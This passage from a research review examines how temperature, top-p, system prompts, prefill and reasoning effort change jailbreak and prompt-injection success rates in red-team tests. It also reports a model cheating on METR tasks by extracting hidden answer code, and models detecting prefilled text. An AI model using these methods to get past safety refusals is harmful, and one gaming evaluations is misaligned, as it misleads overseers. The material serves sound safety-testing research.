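If none of 300 tries fails, the tester can claim with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3 in 300, or 1 per cent. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The same rule gives the bound of 3 in 10,000 for a test of 10,000 ordinary prompts, in the discussion of what queries can guarantee.

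The bound applies only to the settings used in the test. In the example, 300 tries at temperature 0.5 have a 97 per cent chance of producing only refusals. The tester could then correctly say that the model complies less than 1 per cent of the time at that temperature, even though it complies 9 per cent of the time at temperature 2.

Both formulas also assume that every try has the same chance of compliance and that no try affects another. Neither assumption is safe with a closed model. An input classifier may block identical text every time, in which case 300 blocked requests amount to one observation. If the developer updates the model halfway through the test, the tries no longer all have the same chance of compliance.

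The assumption fails more badly when a tester pools different prompts. Take 100 prompts with an average compliance rate of 1 per cent. If each prompt has that same rate, about 63 of them will produce a compliant answer at least once in 100 tries. But if one prompt always works and the other 99 never do, the tester will find one failing prompt however long the test runs. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) deal with this by giving each prompt $i$ its own probability $p_i$ and assuming independence only between repeated tries of the same prompt. The expected share of $N$ prompts that fail at least once in $k$ tries is then

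$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right]$$

Real failures do cluster on particular prompts. *SafeChain* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 reasoning models, including two available to the researchers only through an API. Each model received 60 forbidden requests five times each, and an answer counted as safe only after the reasoning had been examined as well. For Kimi k1.5, one of the two API models, 72.7 per cent of the individual answers were safe. If every request had been equally likely to get a safe answer, all five answers would have been safe for 20 per cent of the requests, but the actual figure was 41.7 per cent. For the other, an experimental Gemini 2.0 model, 88.0 per cent of the answers were safe, so the same calculation gives 53 per cent, but the actual figure was 76.7 per cent.

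Repeating the same prompts finds fewer new failures than the simple formula predicts, but it still finds many. A tester who sent each request to Kimi k1.5 once would have expected 27 per cent of them to fail. Five tries at the same setting raised that to 58 per cent.

### Experiments that found a clear effect

*Refusal-Gated Decoding* (Howard, Su and colleagues, 2026) traces the concern about sampling settings to Huang and colleagues, who reported in 2023 that changing these settings was enough to make aligned open-weight models produce many more harmful answers. Hughes and colleagues found in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) that attack success grows predictably with the number of attempts.

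*Refusal-Gated Decoding* reports the most careful of the recent experiments. Howard and colleagues gave 2,650 prompts, none containing a special attack, to seven open-weight models with up to 27 billion parameters. They first collected each model's answers under greedy decoding (temperature 0), which always picks the most probable token. For each prompt that a model refused, they then sampled ten answers at temperatures 1, 1.5 and 2. The table shows the share of refused prompts that got at least one coherent non-refusal among the ten answers.

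| Model | Temperature 1 | Temperature 1.5 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.2% | 21.7% | 25.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 10.9% | 14.9% | 20.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 14.2% | 18.6% | 28.4% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 10.5% | 15.8% | 20.3% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 16.9% | 25.8% | 38.2% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 6.8% | 10.1% | 14.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.2% | 5.9% | 15.6% |

Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 multiplied the figure by about one and a half for Qwen2.5-7B and by about five for Llama-3.1-8B. A tester who ran every prompt once at temperature 0 would have recorded all of these prompts as refused, yet at temperature 1, an ordinary setting, the models complied at least once on 3 to 17 per cent of them.

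These figures are not rates of harm, because about half of the 2,650 prompts were ones a model should answer. The models had refused some of those too, so some of the lost refusals were improvements. The labels look reasonably sound. A panel of three judge models classified the answers, and its labels matched those of the majority of three human readers on 45 of 50 answers. The panel labeled the other five as refusals and most of the readers did not, so if anything it undercounts non-refusals.

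High temperatures also produce nonsense, which a careless tester can mistake for a change in safety. With Llama-3.1-8B's standard top-p of 0.9, an automatic detector flagged 70.5 per cent of answers as degenerate at temperature 1.5 and nearly all at temperature 2. Howard and colleagues switched that model to a different method of cutting off unlikely tokens and excluded degenerate answers from the counts for every model.

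Jiang and colleagues found a similar trend in two small reasoning models that DeepSeek had derived from its larger model R1. They scored a prompt as safe only if all of the model's answers to it were safe. For the smaller model, which has 7 billion parameters, the share of safe prompts fell from 30 per cent to less than 20 per cent as the temperature rose to 1.2. Changing top-p or top-k made no significant difference.

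In *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making Before Chain-of-Thought Generation*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on the same two models after training them to decide whether to refuse before they start reasoning. The attack success rate, here the share of harmful prompts that the model failed to refuse, again rose with temperature. On a set of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals), it rose markedly once the temperature passed 0.8. Top-p and top-k had milder effects in the same direction. Because both papers tested versions of the same two models, their results are not fully independent evidence.

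### Experiments that found little

In *Risk-Adjusted Harm Scoring for Automated Red Teaming for LLMs in Financial Services*, Dimino, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026) asked nine open-weight models for help with financial misconduct, using 989 prompts at temperatures 0, 0.5 and 1. They report that attack success, the share of prompts that got actionable harmful instructions, rose consistently with temperature. But between temperatures 0 and 1, the largest rise was 3.4 percentage points, five models rose by less than two points, and one fell by 2.5.

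Changes this small are hard to distinguish from chance. If each rate rests on one answer per prompt, chance could move a rate near 88 per cent by up to about two points either way. But eight of the nine models moved upward. If rises and falls were equally likely, that many rises would happen only about 2 per cent of the time, although several of the models are closely related and may behave alike. A small real effect seems likely, but it is far smaller than the effect of persistence in the same study. For Nemotron-3-Nano, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 added 0.6 points to a rate of 53.3 per cent. When another model could rephrase the request over up to five turns, all at temperature 0, the rate reached 95.9 per cent.

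Monteuuis and colleagues at Qualcomm ran four published jailbreak methods against five open-weight models with between 1 and 70 billion parameters. When they tested finished jailbreak prompts at temperatures from 0 to 1, the share that succeeded changed by at most 18 percentage points, in no consistent direction. When they varied the temperature during the search for jailbreaks, only the 70-billion-parameter model showed a steady rise in success, and the rise was mild. Their introduction gives the example of a jailbreak that succeeds 10 per cent of the time at temperature 0 and 40 per cent at temperature 1, but this is hypothetical and larger than any effect they measured.

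The paper's conclusion that researchers need not report the target model's temperature goes too far. One part of the paper describes a test set of 10 prompts, and another part gives 1,000. If the smaller number is right, a single changed result moves the rate by 10 points, and the test could not have detected an effect as small as the one in the financial study. An 18-point difference is also too large to leave out of a report, even if nobody can predict its direction.

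The judge model's temperature mattered much more in the experiments by Monteuuis and colleagues. At a temperature above 0, a judge may classify the same answer as harmful one time and harmless the next. They give the example of ten answers, seven clearly harmful and three borderline, for which the measured attack success rate can be anywhere from 70 to 100 per cent, depending on the borderline verdicts. Raising the judge's temperature from 0 to 1 changed the attack success rate by between 15 and 54 percentage points. The largest change was a fall from 86 to 32 per cent, under a rule that counted a jailbreak only if ten verdicts in a row were "harmful".

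The paper's introduction describes the same 54 points as inflation of the success rate, so the paper is inconsistent about whether the rate rose or fell. We should expect a fall under the ten-verdict rule, because a judge that calls an answer harmful nine times in ten will do so ten times in a row only 35 per cent of the time. With a single verdict, the judge's randomness can raise or lower the result.

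In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied system prompts, running their main experiments on seven open-weight models at temperature 0. When they varied the temperature separately, the differences caused by system prompts persisted in these models at every temperature they tried, in patterns that varied from attack to attack. We can't infer much from this about how large the effect of temperature is by itself.

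### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement probably comes from differences in how often the tested prompts succeeded to begin with. In the two-token example, raising the temperature moves both probabilities towards one half. Going from temperature 1 to temperature 2 raises the compliance rate for one request from 1 per cent to 9 per cent, but lowers the success rate of a jailbreak from 99 per cent to 91 per cent. A test set with equal numbers of both would average exactly 50 per cent at every temperature, even though the setting changed the odds for every prompt.

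Howard and colleagues tested only prompts that the model refused at temperature 0, so randomness could only weaken the refusals. In the financial study, seven of the nine models started at 79 per cent or above and had far more room to fall than to rise. A search had already selected the jailbreaks at Qualcomm because they worked. An average near zero is unsurprising in these last two cases, and it would not help a tester who wants to know whether a firm refusal holds.

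The studies' temperature ranges also barely overlap. The two studies with the weakest effects stopped at temperature 1, and the study with the best-documented effect started at 1. In the example, compliance rises by one point between temperatures 0 and 1 and by another eight points between 1 and 2.

The measured effect also depends on how answers are counted. At temperature 2, the seven models in *Refusal-Gated Decoding* kept 91.9 per cent of their refusals on average, a loss of about 8 per cent. Counted by prompt over ten answers, the same sampling produced the rates of 14.5 to 38.2 per cent in the table. A study that samples one answer per prompt will therefore report a much smaller effect than one that samples ten, even if the models behave identically.

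Top-p can suppress the effect of temperature until the temperature is high enough. Suppose that the software applies the temperature first and then a top-p of 0.95. In the example at temperature 1.5, the refusal token has a probability of 95.5 per cent, which exceeds the threshold on its own, so the sampler discards the compliant token and the model always refuses. At temperature 2, the refusal token has only 90.9 per cent, so the sampler keeps the compliant token and the model can comply. Qwen3.8-27B, which ran with this top-p, shows a similar pattern on one of the three prompt sets. It kept 97.1 per cent of its refusals at temperature 1, 95.7 per cent at 1.5 and 87.1 per cent at 2. Howard and colleagues did not test whether top-p was the cause.

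For the same reason, the weak effects found for top-p and top-k may not hold for models that almost always refuse, because the rarest tokens may be their only route to a failure. The models in *SafeChain* failed most prompts at least once, and for such models these tokens hardly affect the score. If the refusal token has a probability of 99.5 per cent, a top-p of 0.999 leaves about one chance in 200 of compliance, and a top-p of 0.99 leaves none. Anthropic changed its default top-p from 0.999 to 0.99 in May 2025. None of these studies varied top-p on a model that refuses so reliably, so the size of the effect in practice is unknown.

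The two-token example probably overstates the danger in one respect, because a model can refuse in many ways. Howard and colleagues found that 87 of the 91 greedy refusals that Qwen2.5-7B gave to one set of harmful prompts began with the same words, "I'm sorry, but I". At temperature 2, 43 per cent of the sampled answers to refused prompts departed from the greedy opening within four tokens, but about half of those answers were still refusals in different words.

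Loss of coherence may have the same effect. The one model whose success rate fell steadily in the financial study was among the smallest, and Dimino and colleagues suggest that added randomness made its answers too muddled to count as usable instructions. This is a guess, but it is plausible given how quickly Llama-3.1-8B became incoherent at high temperatures.

### Why temperature 0 does not guarantee the same answer

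Many testers choose temperature 0 so that others can repeat their results. This often fails on a shared server, which may not perform every calculation in exactly the same way each time. Monteuuis and colleagues sent harmless prompts, ten times each, to two closed models at temperature 0. Answers from Claude Haiku 4.5 were identical 98.5 per cent of the time, and answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6 were identical 58.5 per cent of the time.

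Rounding is part of the explanation. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. For example, a machine that keeps four digits rounds 1,000 plus 0.4 back to 1,000, and adding a second 0.4 still gives 1,000. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 1,000 plus 0.8 rounds to 1,001.

A language model adds up many numbers to produce each logit. To save money, a server processes requests from many customers in batches, and the batch size can change the order of the additions. The same prompt can then get slightly different logits depending on how busy the server is. This usually has no visible effect, because the top token leads by a wide margin. But when two tokens are almost tied, a tiny difference can change which comes first. The model then continues from a different token, and the two answers may have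 little in common by the end.

Stored calculations can have a similar effect. Howard and colleagues ran their models with vLLM, a program for serving language models that can reuse earlier calculations for the same prompt. Their greedy answers occasionally changed depending on what vLLM had stored. They controlled their own machines and could clear the stored calculations between runs. A customer of a closed model can't see the batch, the stored calculations or the hardware, and so can't tell whether two answers differ because of rounding or because the model changed. The test on the Claude models did not establish the cause either.

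The more serious problem for a red-teamer is that repeated tries at temperature 0 are not independent draws. They vary only where tokens are nearly tied. If the refusal token leads by 99 to 1, rounding will never change the result, and the model will refuse in all of 300 tries. The rule of three would then give an upper bound of 1 per cent on the compliance rate, but those 300 refusals contain little more information than a single one.

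### When the tester cannot change the temperature

Customers, including testers, can't set a custom temperature on the newest Claude models or GPT-6 Astra, so test results match ordinary use more closely. Nobody has to explain why a failure at temperature 2 matters when most people use a lower setting.

In exchange, the tester loses the ability to find out how a modest change in the setting would affect the model's behaviour. If a prompt succeeds 1 per cent of the time at the fixed setting, for example, the tester can't discover whether such a change would leave the rate there or raise it to 9 per cent. When the developer changes a default, the test results describe a configuration that no longer exists, and nobody outside the company can estimate how far off they are.

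Repeated sampling still works, but it takes many requests. In the example, a tester needs 32 tries at temperature 2 for a 95 per cent chance of seeing the model comply, and 299 at temperature 1. A set of 1,000 prompts would therefore take 32,000 or 299,000 requests, if the account's limits allow so many. With log-probabilities, the tester would need only one request per prompt and could also calculate the chance of compliance at any other temperature, at least for that token.

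Testers who can choose the temperature freely can also find rare failures with fewer queries. They could run the whole set at temperature 2, pick out the prompts that failed, and send only those prompts repeatedly at temperature 1. In the two-token case, they could even estimate the odds at temperature 1 from the results at temperature 2. A hundred tries at temperature 2 would give about nine compliant answers, or odds of roughly 1 to 10, and squaring those odds gives about 1 to 99 at temperature 1. Real replies involve too many choices for the conversion to be exact, but the search doesn't depend on it.

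Fixed settings can also affect the judge, since testers often use closed models to classify answers. Chen and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as the judge in their temperature experiment, and Park and colleagues used GPT-4 in their main experiments. A tester who uses GPT-6 Astra as the judge can't set its temperature to 0, the setting that removed the judge's inconsistency in the Qualcomm experiments. The tester can instead use an open-weight judge, or collect several verdicts on each answer and report how often they differ.

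Since testers must rely mainly on repeated tries, a success rate means little unless the report also gives the number of tries and the rule for combining them. Monteuuis and colleagues found that requiring ten harmful verdicts instead of one lowered the rate by 12 to 24 points, with everything else unchanged. A jailbreak that usually fails is still a threat if an attacker needs only one success, so the natural measure in that case is "at least one success in $k$ tries". "Success on every try" measures a jailbreak's reliability, which is useful to know, but it will make a model look safer.

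### What remains unknown about closed models

The experiments described here that varied the temperature on a fixed set of harmful prompts all used open-weight models with at most 72 billion parameters. The evidence from closed models is thinner. Jiang and colleagues ran Kimi and Gemini at temperature 0 and at default sampling settings. The share of safe answers differed by less than four percentage points, and neither setting was consistently safer. But the runs at temperature 0 used several times as many prompts, so the comparison is rough. The test on Claude used harmless prompts and a single temperature. Monteuuis and colleagues left commercial models out of their attack experiments, partly because such tests would probably violate the providers' terms of service. They call it an open question whether their results carry over to more heavily trained models such as Claude. Longpre and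 colleagues describe how terms of service can deter this kind of testing.

A closed model could easily be both safer and more sensitive to temperature. Suppose extra training has reduced the rate of compliance with some request to one in a million at temperature 1. By the same arithmetic as before, doubling the temperature would raise it to about one in a thousand. That is a thousandfold increase, yet a tester who sent 300 requests at the higher temperature would still have about a 74 per cent chance of seeing only refusals. Finding no difference between temperatures on a well-guarded model is therefore weak evidence that temperature doesn't matter.

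Safety classifiers make the results even harder to interpret. An input classifier acts before any sampling, so it blocks the same share of prompts at every temperature. An output classifier checks a different answer each time. More random answers might include wording that it fails to recognise, or they might be too incoherent to do any harm. Experiments on open-weight models without classifiers can't show which effect is larger. Testers would need to vary the sampling on the closed model while watching how its classifiers respond. Charnock and colleagues would allow both at the second of their three access levels, but ordinary customers of the newest models can do neither.

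## Do system prompts, prefills and reasoning settings change what a test finds?

Temperature affects how the sampler picks a token after the model has scored all the candidates. System prompts, prefills and reasoning affect the scores themselves, because the model computes them from all the text that comes before. Write $s$ for the system prompt, $x$ for the request, $r$ for the model's reasoning and $y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}$ for the reply so far. At temperature 1, the next token has the probability

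$$p(y_t \mid s, x, r, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

A system prompt changes $s$, the effort setting changes how long $r$ tends to be, and a prefill lets the tester write the first few tokens of $y$. Each of these can change which token ranks first, which temperature never does. A model may therefore refuse a request every time at temperature 0 under one system prompt and comply every time under another.

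### The same attack under different system prompts

Park and colleagues kept the attack fixed and changed only the system prompt. They used three published attack methods to turn 50 harmful requests into jailbreaks against each of seven small open-weight models in its default state. Then they sent the same jailbreaks to the same models under system prompts that described five personalities, one for each of the Big Five personality traits. These system prompts were not meant to affect safety. The table shows the share of requests that succeeded with one of the three attacks, which uses log-probabilities to guide its search.

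| Model | Default | Lowest of five personalities | Highest of five personalities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 2% | 10% | 58% |
| Llama-2-13B | 14% | 6% | 38% |
| Llama-3-8B | 88% | 72% | 84% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 38% | 86% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92% | 90% | 96% |
| Mistral-7B | 98% | 92% | 100% |
| Vicuna-7B | 96% | 94% | 98% |

With Llama-2-7B, a conscientious personality raised successes under one attack from 1 in 50 to 29 in 50. The same personality added only four percentage points under a second attack and nothing under the third, so conscientiousness isn't unsafe in itself. Under one of the other attacks, success against Llama-3.1-8B instead fell from 54 per cent to as little as 2 per cent.

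Park and colleagues also report that in 18 of the 21 combinations of model and attack, at least one personality produced a higher success rate than the default. Chance alone could explain this result. If the six states, including the default, did not differ, the default would have the highest success rate about one time in six, so some personality would beat it in 17 or 18 of the 21 combinations. The largest changes are stronger evidence, because an increase from 1 success to 29 is too large to attribute to chance.

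Increases in attack success are also more informative to a tester than decreases. The attack methods had searched for jailbreaks that worked in the default state, and a jailbreak tuned to one context may stop working in another. An attacker who knew about the new system prompt could run the search again. The increases occurred without any tuning to the new system prompt.

When the researchers sent the harmful requests without an attack, none succeeded in any state. A tester who tried only plain requests would have concluded that the system prompt made no difference.

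Ordinary job descriptions had similar effects. Park and colleagues tried 15 role prompts, which users had shared online, on a model with a default success rate of 14 per cent. A prompt for a philosophy tutor raised the rate by 50 percentage points, and one for a performance engineer lowered it by 10.

Even the wording of a personality prompt matters. For Llama-2-13B, the original prompt for an agreeable personality lowered the success rate from 14 to 6 per cent, but ten paraphrases of it averaged 18.4 per cent. The paraphrases of the other four prompts also averaged higher success rates than the originals. The five traits kept the same ranking, as Park and colleagues stress, but a tester who used only the original wording would have thought agreeableness made this model safer.

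They suggest that testers report how much the success rate varies across states as well as its default value. Their indicator, with success rates written as fractions, is

$$\text{SSI} = 1 - 2\,\text{Std}_{s}\left(\text{ASR}(s)\right)$$

Llama-2-7B's six rates under the attack in the table have a standard deviation of 0.20, which gives an indicator of 0.60. Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B have nearly the same default rate but score 0.88 and 0.62. Rises and falls in the rate lower the indicator equally, and Llama-3.1-8B scores badly because two personalities made the attack fail more often. A model that every attack broke in every state would score a perfect 1. For testers worried about attackers, the highest rate found is probably more useful than the indicator.

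### The prompt in the vendor's product

The models in that study are small, and several are old. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 includes a comparison on a closed model, using Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Anthropic ran 49 malicious requests and 61 legitimate or borderline ones, ten times each, then repeated the test with two protective measures: the Claude Code system prompt with additional instructions, and a reminder, whenever the agent read a file, to consider whether the file was malicious.

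| Model | Malicious requests refused, without measures | With measures | Other requests completed, without measures | With measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 83.2% | 99.6% | 91.8% | 95.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 77.8% | 97.4% | 93.1% | 96.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63.1% | 95.1% | 96.6% | 98.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 69.4% | 96.7% | 84.9% | 86.1% |

With both measures in place, Opus 4.6 went from failing on about one malicious attempt in six to about one in 240. All four models also completed more of the other requests, so the measures didn't simply make them refuse everything. The gap between Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.5 shrank from 20 points to less than five. Because Anthropic added both measures together, the figures don't show how much the system prompt contributed.

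Protective system prompts also weaken deliberate attacks. *RAID* (2025), a paper about an automated attack, reports that the attack succeeded almost every time on open-weight models without a system prompt, but 60 per cent of the time on Llama-2-7B with a basic protective one. An older attack succeeded 50 per cent of the time under the basic prompt and 20 per cent under a more complex one.

A vendor can change such a prompt while the product is in use. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when answering unrelated questions on the social network X. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt of the bot that answers users there, and then began publishing Grok's system prompts. This is the company's own account, not a controlled experiment. If it is right, a tester who sent the same questions through the API that day, with a different system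 prompt, would probably have noticed nothing unusual.

A test with an empty system prompt doesn't reproduce the conditions of the vendor's app, which runs with the vendor's prompt, or of a customer's deployment, such as a tutoring service built on the same model with its own prompt. An empty prompt is still a convenient common baseline for comparing models, but the results may overstate the failures of a product with a protective prompt, such as Claude Code, or understate those of a product whose prompt happens to weaken refusals.

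A tester can reproduce a customer's deployment if the customer hands over the system prompt. A tester who doesn't know the prompt behind a vendor's app has to test the app itself, usually without control over the other settings. Testers can also try many plausible prompts, but this gets expensive. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) treats every pairing of a model and a system prompt as a separate variant. It tests one small model, Gemma 3 4B, with 100 realistic system prompts and 2,622 attacks per variant, for a total of 262,200 requests.

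Instructions may also affect misconduct that nobody is trying to provoke. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR believes that the prompts in its testing software and the exact wording of the tasks can influence how often a model cheats. It did not publish an experiment that varied them, so the size of the effect is unknown.

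Even a modest effect could matter, because the headline result depended on how METR treated the cheating. METR estimates how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. Counting cheating as failure gave about 11 hours, discarding those attempts gave 71 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR considers none of the three a robust measurement.

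### Why evaluators wrote the start of the reply

Prefill is useful because a refusal usually begins with the first few words. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, cite earlier work showing that a small number of opening tokens largely determines whether ordinary chat models refuse. To a first approximation, the chance of a harmful answer is the product of two probabilities:

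$$p(\text{harm}) = p(\text{compliant opening}) \times p(\text{harm} \mid \text{compliant opening})$$

If a model opens compliantly 1 per cent of the time and gives a harmful answer in half of those cases, its overall rate of harmful answers is 0.5 per cent. A tester who can only repeat the request needs 598 tries for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one harmful answer, while a tester who can prefill a compliant opening needs only five. But prefilling measures only how often a compliant opening leads to a harmful answer. Measuring how often the model opens compliantly requires log-probabilities or a great many samples, and the newest closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic offer neither log-probabilities nor prefill.

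Evaluators also use prefills to put a model into situations that it rarely reaches by itself. In a misalignment-continuation test, they write a history in which the model has already begun a seriously harmful course of action, and see whether it continues.

### Models that notice the insertion

Such tests assume that the model treats the inserted text as its own. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*. Four of the six researchers work at AISI. The team first asked harmless either-or questions, such as whether the model preferred indie or blockbuster games, because a model that backs away from a harmful prefill may be reacting to the harm and not to the insertion. For each model, they kept only the questions that it answered the same way in seven wordings.

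They then inserted text arguing for the other option into the model's reasoning, the start of its answer or an earlier turn of the conversation. For closed models that do not accept prefilled reasoning, they put the text in a visible block marked as thinking, which is an imperfect substitute. After the model had continued, they asked it whether someone else had written any of its earlier text.

Claude Opus 4.5 detected inserted text in 9 to 35 per cent of cases and never flagged text it had written itself. It did best on inserted reasoning and worst on invented earlier turns. The researchers regard these rates as low estimates, because the model had to say whether it had written the text without reasoning first. With the most helpful prompting they tried, it detected 95 per cent of the inserted reasoning. Warning models about possible prefills also produced more false alarms.

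Opus 4.5's reports often did not match its behaviour. With prefilled answers, it recognised the insertion but went along with it in 28 per cent of cases. With invented earlier turns, it returned to its own preference without reporting anything unusual, also in 28 per cent of cases. An evaluator who relied on asking the model whether it had noticed the invented turns would miss this second group. These cases may not involve any recognition, however, since a model with a stable preference may return to it whoever wrote the text.

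Wang and colleagues also used more realistic material in misalignment-continuation tests, where Opus 4.5 denied writing 88 per cent of the inserted histories. However, a model might deny writing anything so harmful even if it had. The researchers could not measure these false alarms because they had no examples of equally bad conduct that the model had produced itself.

Results on harmless transcripts give some support to that suspicion. Opus 4.5 was good at recognising its own work in software tasks but close to chance in ordinary chats, while GPT-5.2 showed the opposite pattern. Claude Opus 4.6 labelled nearly all the software transcripts as not its own, including most of the successful ones it had produced. Some of the apparent skill came from formatting. The testing software had inserted hidden tags into GPT-5.2's messages. Opus 4.5 cited these tags as a clue, and its answers changed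 when the researchers removed them.

In a further experiment on 14 models, the researchers replaced a turn in an existing conversation and asked the model to continue. Only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 ever objected, without being asked, that they had not written the earlier text, and they did so rarely.

### Whether prefill was still worth having

Prefill was a good way to find failures. If a model continues a prefilled opening into harmful instructions, the failure is real whether or not the model knew that someone else had written the opening. Refusals are harder to interpret, because a model may decline to continue a harmful history either because of the harm or because it recognised that the history had been inserted. With Opus 4.5, an evaluator could not rule out the second explanation.

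Testers could improve prefill tests by imitating the target model's own responses, which made detection of inserted reasoning less likely. Rewriting the reasoning in another model's style made Claude models much more likely to detect it. Once the developer disables prefill, outsiders cannot use such improvements or check whether newer models have become better at spotting insertions. Wang and colleagues could run their main experiment only on models that accept prefills.

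Testers can still write whole earlier turns for many closed models. Opus 4.5 detected this kind of insertion least often, so it remains a workable method for misalignment-continuation tests. It is a poor replacement for prefill when measuring what follows a compliant opening, because the model starts a fresh reply and can refuse in its first words. Removing prefill protects the product, since attackers lose the same shortcut, but outsiders can no longer easily tell whether a model would stop partway through a harmful answer or relies entirely on refusing at the start.

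### When more reasoning helps

Reasoning lets a model work out what a request is for before answering it. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (January 2025) presented evidence that models resist attacks better when they spend more computation on an answer, even without training aimed at those attacks. It also found exceptions.

Some of the largest gains appear in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (Fu, Shahgir and colleagues, 2026), which studied requests whose harmful purpose was not stated in any one place, so the model had to infer it from separate pieces of text. In some tests, the pieces were scattered through a long book. The table gives the share of safe answers from two of OpenAI's gpt-oss models at each effort level.

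| Effort | gpt-oss-120b, pieces only | gpt-oss-120b, 64,000 tokens of text | gpt-oss-20b, 16,000 tokens of text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 72% | 12% | 7% |
| Medium | 91% | 40% | 60% |
| High | 92% | 63% | 76% |

On the 64,000-token test, the model nearly always failed at low reasoning effort but usually passed at high effort, so a tester's conclusion would depend on the setting used. On the short version, raising effort from medium to high made almost no difference. When the harmful request appeared whole, the larger model gave a safe answer at least 98 per cent of the time in the main experiment, which left little for extra reasoning to improve.

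A judge model scored each answer from 1 to 5 for how far it fulfilled the harmful purpose, and only a 5 counted as unsafe, so a "safe" answer could still partly serve that purpose. But the model's reasoning supports the result. The smaller model put the pieces together without recognising the harm in 73 per cent of its answers at low effort and 13 per cent at high effort. Fu and colleagues note that this does not prove that better recognition caused all of the improvement.

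### When it doesn't

Ri and colleagues compared four open-weight models with reasoning on and off. They sampled 32 answers to each of 2,500 harmful and 2,885 harmless requests in both modes, and recorded whether most of the answers were refusals. Depending on the model and the set of requests, this result was the same in both modes for 70 to 97 per cent of requests. Where it changed, three models tended to comply more with reasoning on, and gpt-oss-20b tended to refuse more. No model became both less willing to help with harmful requests and less likely to refuse harmless ones.

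A majority label is a coarse measure for red-teaming because a rise in compliance from 1 to 9 per cent does not change it. Ri and colleagues also counted any shift in the right direction and reached the same conclusion about the trade-off.

They think that whether a model refuses is mostly settled early in its reasoning. When they stopped the reasoning after its first fifth and sampled eight final answers from that point, the answers usually agreed on whether to refuse. If that holds for other models, raising the reasoning effort would often lengthen the reasoning without changing whether the model refuses. This fits poorly with the results from Fu and colleagues, but their requests hid the purpose, which a model has to infer before it can affect the decision.

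More reasoning gives a model little protection against attacks that target the reasoning itself. *Strong but Brittle* (2025) tested several such attacks on gpt-oss at all three effort levels, and the two strongest succeeded more than 85 per cent of the time at every level. On a closed model, GPT-5-mini, the attack in *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025) succeeded 76 per cent of the time at low effort and 68 per cent at high effort. With 50 requests, the difference is four successes, which could easily be chance. The rate at the "minimal" level was also below the rate at low effort, so success did not fall steadily as effort rose.

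*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) offers one explanation for the mixed results. It proposes that extra computation helps more when the parts of an attack resemble the model's training data, so models that already resist attacks gain the most. This would explain why an unfamiliar attack on the reasoning defeats gpt-oss at every effort level while a familiar kind of harm, once pieced together, does not. But outsiders can't test this explanation on a closed model without knowing its training data.

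Whether the attacker can read the reasoning also matters. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found that smaller open-weight models resisted attacks better with more reasoning as long as the reasoning stayed hidden. When the attacker could see it, more reasoning consistently made them less robust. Tests on an open-weight model with visible reasoning may therefore show that more reasoning reduces robustness, even if it increases robustness in a closed model that shows only a summary.

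### Opposite results within one system card

Anthropic's figures for prompt injection show how hard it is to predict whether extended reasoning will make attacks more or less likely to succeed. A prompt injection is a malicious instruction hidden in something an agent reads, such as a web page or an email. The table gives the success rate for single attempts against models without extra safeguards, first with extended reasoning and then without it.

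| Model | Coding | Using a computer | Using a browser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% / 0.0% | 17.8% / 20.0% | 0.29% / 0.49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.3% / 0.7% | 28.0% / 35.4% | 6.40% / 5.06% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.3% / 31.6% | 41.8% / 19.0% | 20.45% / 16.23% |

Reasoning lowered the success rate in five of the nine comparisons and raised it in three. Sonnet 4.5 did much better with reasoning when coding and much worse when using a computer.

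A separate benchmark run by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for security flaws, gave attackers up to 100 attempts in each of 19 scenarios. Attacks on Opus 4.6 succeeded in 21.7 per cent of cases with reasoning and 14.8 per cent without. Anthropic could not find out why, because Gray Swan had withheld the scenarios and the model's answers from it. Anthropic says previous Claude models, by contrast, became more robust with reasoning, but both older models in the table did worse with reasoning in the browser test.

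Small samples may account for some of the differences. When attackers had 200 attempts to make Opus 4.6 misuse a computer, they succeeded on 78.6 per cent of their goals with the model's reasoning on and 85.7 per cent with it off. All of Anthropic's percentages for 200 attempts at computer use are multiples of one fourteenth, so the test probably had 14 goals and the two results differed by one goal.

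### What a tester loses without an off switch

When a model always reasons, outsiders can no longer fully compare its behavior with and without reasoning. This hardly affects tests of ordinary use, because customers cannot turn reasoning off either. But *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* warns of attacks that make a model think less. If testers could turn reasoning off, they could estimate how much such an attack might achieve without having to find one that works.

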